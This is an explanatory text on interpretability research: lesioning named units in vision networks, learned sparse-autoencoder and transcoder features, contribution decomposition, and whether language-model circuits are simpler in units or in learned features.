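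Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to test whether the units themselves were special. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later found a significant loss of matched concepts in both networks it tested. Rotation doesn't remove any information, so a layer can be just as useful for classification without units that match concepts.

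The result is good evidence that nameable features align with units more often than with random directions. It doesn't establish that units are the best directions, because a method that searches for directions could find concepts that no unit matches.

### Lesioning units with names

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined concept matching with lesions in VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes, although the training data had no airplane label. A threshold on that unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy (chance was 50%).

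For each scene class, the researchers zeroed the units one at a time and ranked them by how much this harmed recognition of the class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of group lesions on separate images. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units zeroed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
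|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy in the middle column is 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%. On average across all 365 classes, zeroing a class's 20 most important units similarly lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while zeroing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

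Units that mattered to many classes matched concepts better than units that mattered to only one class or to none. This makes sense if nameable features are reusable parts, such as snow or trees, that help to recognise several scenes. The list of concepts may also contribute, because it is likely to include common objects but may have no label for something found in only one kind of scene. Whatever the reason, some units that a class needs are hard to name.

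In the ski resort lesions, the researchers chose units for their effects and looked up their concepts afterward, so the lesions don't directly test the units' names. A more direct test is to choose units by name and check whether the lesion affects the named thing. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

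They also set 20 door units to high activity at chosen positions. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. These units can therefore be sufficient to produce a door, but only in a suitable setting. Both experiments support the units' names better than a match score alone could. However, nearly half of the tree area remained after the first lesion, so other units must also help to draw trees.

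### Lesioning learned directions

To lesion features that don't line up with units, a researcher first has to find their directions. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the layer's activations h as a sum:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the learned direction of one feature, and the matching f is that feature's activation for the current input. The term b is a constant, and e is the error, the part of h that the autoencoder does not reproduce. The researcher lesions feature 2 by subtracting f₂d₂ from h or by fixing f₂ at its mean.

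Subtracting a feature's contribution can be cleaner than removing its direction. In the example of fur, wheels and water, removing the wheels direction lowers the fur reading by 25% even in photographs without wheels. Suppose an autoencoder uses the three directions and takes the readings described above as its feature activations. In a photograph with only fur, the wheels activation is zero, so subtracting the wheels feature changes nothing. When fur and wheels occur together, the lesion is still imperfect, because it raises the fur reading from 0.5 to only 0.75, and the reading would be 1 if the photograph had no wheels.

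Researchers can also use learned features to test whether a network depends on something that no single unit represents, such as the name directions in GPT-2 described earlier. The same standards of evidence apply to learned features as to units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats units, directions and autoencoder features alike for this purpose, as single numbers that a network computes from its input.

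The error e creates a problem that unit lesions don't have. If the researcher keeps e, it may still carry some of the feature that the lesion was supposed to remove. If the researcher discards e, the network is damaged before the lesion begins, so the right baseline is the network running on the full reconstruction, not the original network.

Learned features can also divide concepts poorly. One feature may split into several narrower ones, so that lesioning any one of them removes only a fraction of the signal. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a "dog" feature might be inactive for poodles because a separate "poodle" feature covers them. Lesioning the "dog" feature would then leave poodle recognition intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need a general dog feature.

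Methods differ in how well they recover a model's true directions, which are generally unknown in trained models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a model whose feed-forward output is, by design, a sum of a few known directions, one per active unit. It compares a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the feed-forward layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, which is trained to predict the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's directions were on average 52.6% more similar to the true ones.

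### Different training runs, different features

If a dictionary of learned features describes the network itself, training the dictionary twice should give much the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. They separated features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single unit from all the others. Their counts give the following shares of features with a strong match in a second training run:

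| Size of transcoder | Unit-like features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 features | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 features | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million features | 91% | 1% |

Unit-like features are therefore far more stable, but other features recur too. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted about 22,000 recurring features in the largest transcoder, and more than half were not unit-like, which contradicts their claim that only unit-like features recur. The others were active less often, which makes them easy to overlook.

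If a layer carries many more distinctions than a dictionary can represent, two training runs may learn different ones, so a feature that appears in only one run may still be real. But a lesion result that depends on which features one run learned is weak evidence about the network. A researcher should train a second dictionary, find the closest feature and check whether lesioning it has the same effect.

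### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders usually look for patterns in activations, so they can find features that the network represents but doesn't use. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply them to each unit's estimated contribution to the output instead. In its simplest form,

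contribution = activation × slope

This resembles the slope-based estimate described earlier but keeps the sign. A unit with an activation of 4 and a slope of −0.5 contributes −2, so it counts against the answer despite being very active.

The slope at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the output rises one for one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the slope is zero, so the simple estimate is also zero, but silencing the unit would lower the output by 1. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method of this kind, with ten steps.

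Their procedure for ResNet-50, an image classifier, was as follows:

1. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, estimate how much every feature map in a layer contributes to the score of the network's top answer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. This gives a set of "modes", each a group of feature maps that tend to contribute together.
3. Find the mode that is most strongly correlated with a class.
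4. Lesion the feature maps with the largest weights in that mode, and measure accuracy on that class and on others.

For the "black widow" spider class, the researchers used the two most correlated modes. Removing the 2% of feature maps that these modes identified greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those feature maps left a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Across the 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified necessary feature maps more reliably than modes based on activations, and fewer lesions were needed to eliminate a class.

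Part of this advantage is built in, because a method that selects feature maps by their estimated effect on the output should do better in a test of that effect. The researchers also tested on photographs from the same 50,000 they had used to find the modes and link them to classes. This reuse could inflate the lesion effects for both kinds of mode, though it doesn't obviously favour contributions.

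Melander and colleagues added together all the modes related to a class and found that the totals were nearly identical across random seeds. Those totals could stay the same even if each training run divided them into modes differently, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the unstable transcoder features.

In the deeper half of an image transformer, the researchers used activation modes to choose dimensions of the residual stream that were closely associated with a class. Lesioning these dimensions harmed performance on other classes more than on the class itself. The dimensions indicated the class, but the network may have used them to suppress that answer. Lesioning dimensions chosen with contribution modes did harm performance on the intended class, although the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50.

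It is less certain whether the modes correspond to nameable features. Melander and colleagues highlighted the parts of photographs that acted through two violin-related modes, and recognised features such as shiny wood and hands. These descriptions are their own and cover only a few examples, so they need checking with the kind of concept matching that Bau and colleagues used.

### Are language-model circuits simpler in units or learned features?

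A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers have mostly built circuits for language models from learned features, on the assumption that units are too polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge this assumption with a test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers measured how far it favoured the right form over the wrong one, and scored circuits in two ways:

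faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with everything lesioned) / (normal preference − preference with everything lesioned)

completeness = (preference with only the circuit lesioned − preference with everything lesioned) / (normal preference − preference with everything lesioned)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, which means it is sufficient for the task, and a completeness of 0, which means the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Suppose the preference is normally 5 and falls to 0 when everything is lesioned. If it is 4.8 when everything except the circuit is lesioned, and 0.2 when only the circuit is lesioned, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.04.

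A circuit of about 200 feed-forward units scored nearly perfectly on both measures and was about as small as one built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons put units at a disadvantage by using the output of the feed-forward layer, where weights have already mixed the units together. Circuits built from the units themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, and a better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

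The lesions fixed units at their mean activations. If those means were computed over similar sentences, they preserve whatever the sentences have in common. In that case, the 200 units account for the choice between singular and plural, but not for everything the model needs to process the sentence.

Even a small circuit may be hard for a person to understand. In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 units with large estimated effects, then sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. These results support the names of those groups, but they don't cover the other 234 units, which passed the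 same threshold for importance. Even among the 23, one unit in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence for both sides in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, unit-like features accounted for around half of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 57.9% in the smallest to 82.8% in the largest. Much of what transcoders find in these layers is therefore already present in individual units. Unit-like features were much rarer in early layers.

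They also replaced feed-forward layers with simplified versions that kept only the most active units for each token. With a linear step to correct the output, these versions preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But they trained the linear step partly to match the model's predictions, so the comparison favours units if the transcoders had no such training.

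Transcoder features matched specific concepts much better than units did. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the unit and the transcoder feature that best distinguished text with the phrase from text without it. The chosen units averaged 0.988 out of 1 on this test, but the text that activated them most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A unit can be a good statistical indicator of a phrase without being specifically about it. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more units and uses only some of them for each token, the figure for units was 20.1%.

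Units seem a reasonable starting point for late layers and for behaviours such as verb agreement, where they give compact circuits and leave no reconstruction error. Learned features are more promising for early layers and rare, specific concepts. The choice also depends on how much of a unit's activity its label has to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that units were about as interpretable as transcoder features on the strongest activations alone, but became less interpretable with weaker activations included.

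A typical unit-like feature is active only about a third as often as the unit it matches. A researcher could test whether a name based on the feature fits the unit by lesioning the unit only on inputs where the feature is active, and then only on the remaining inputs. If nearly all the damage comes from the first lesion, the name probably describes most of what the network uses the unit for. If the second lesion does as much damage as the first, the network also depends on weaker activations that the name doesn't describe.
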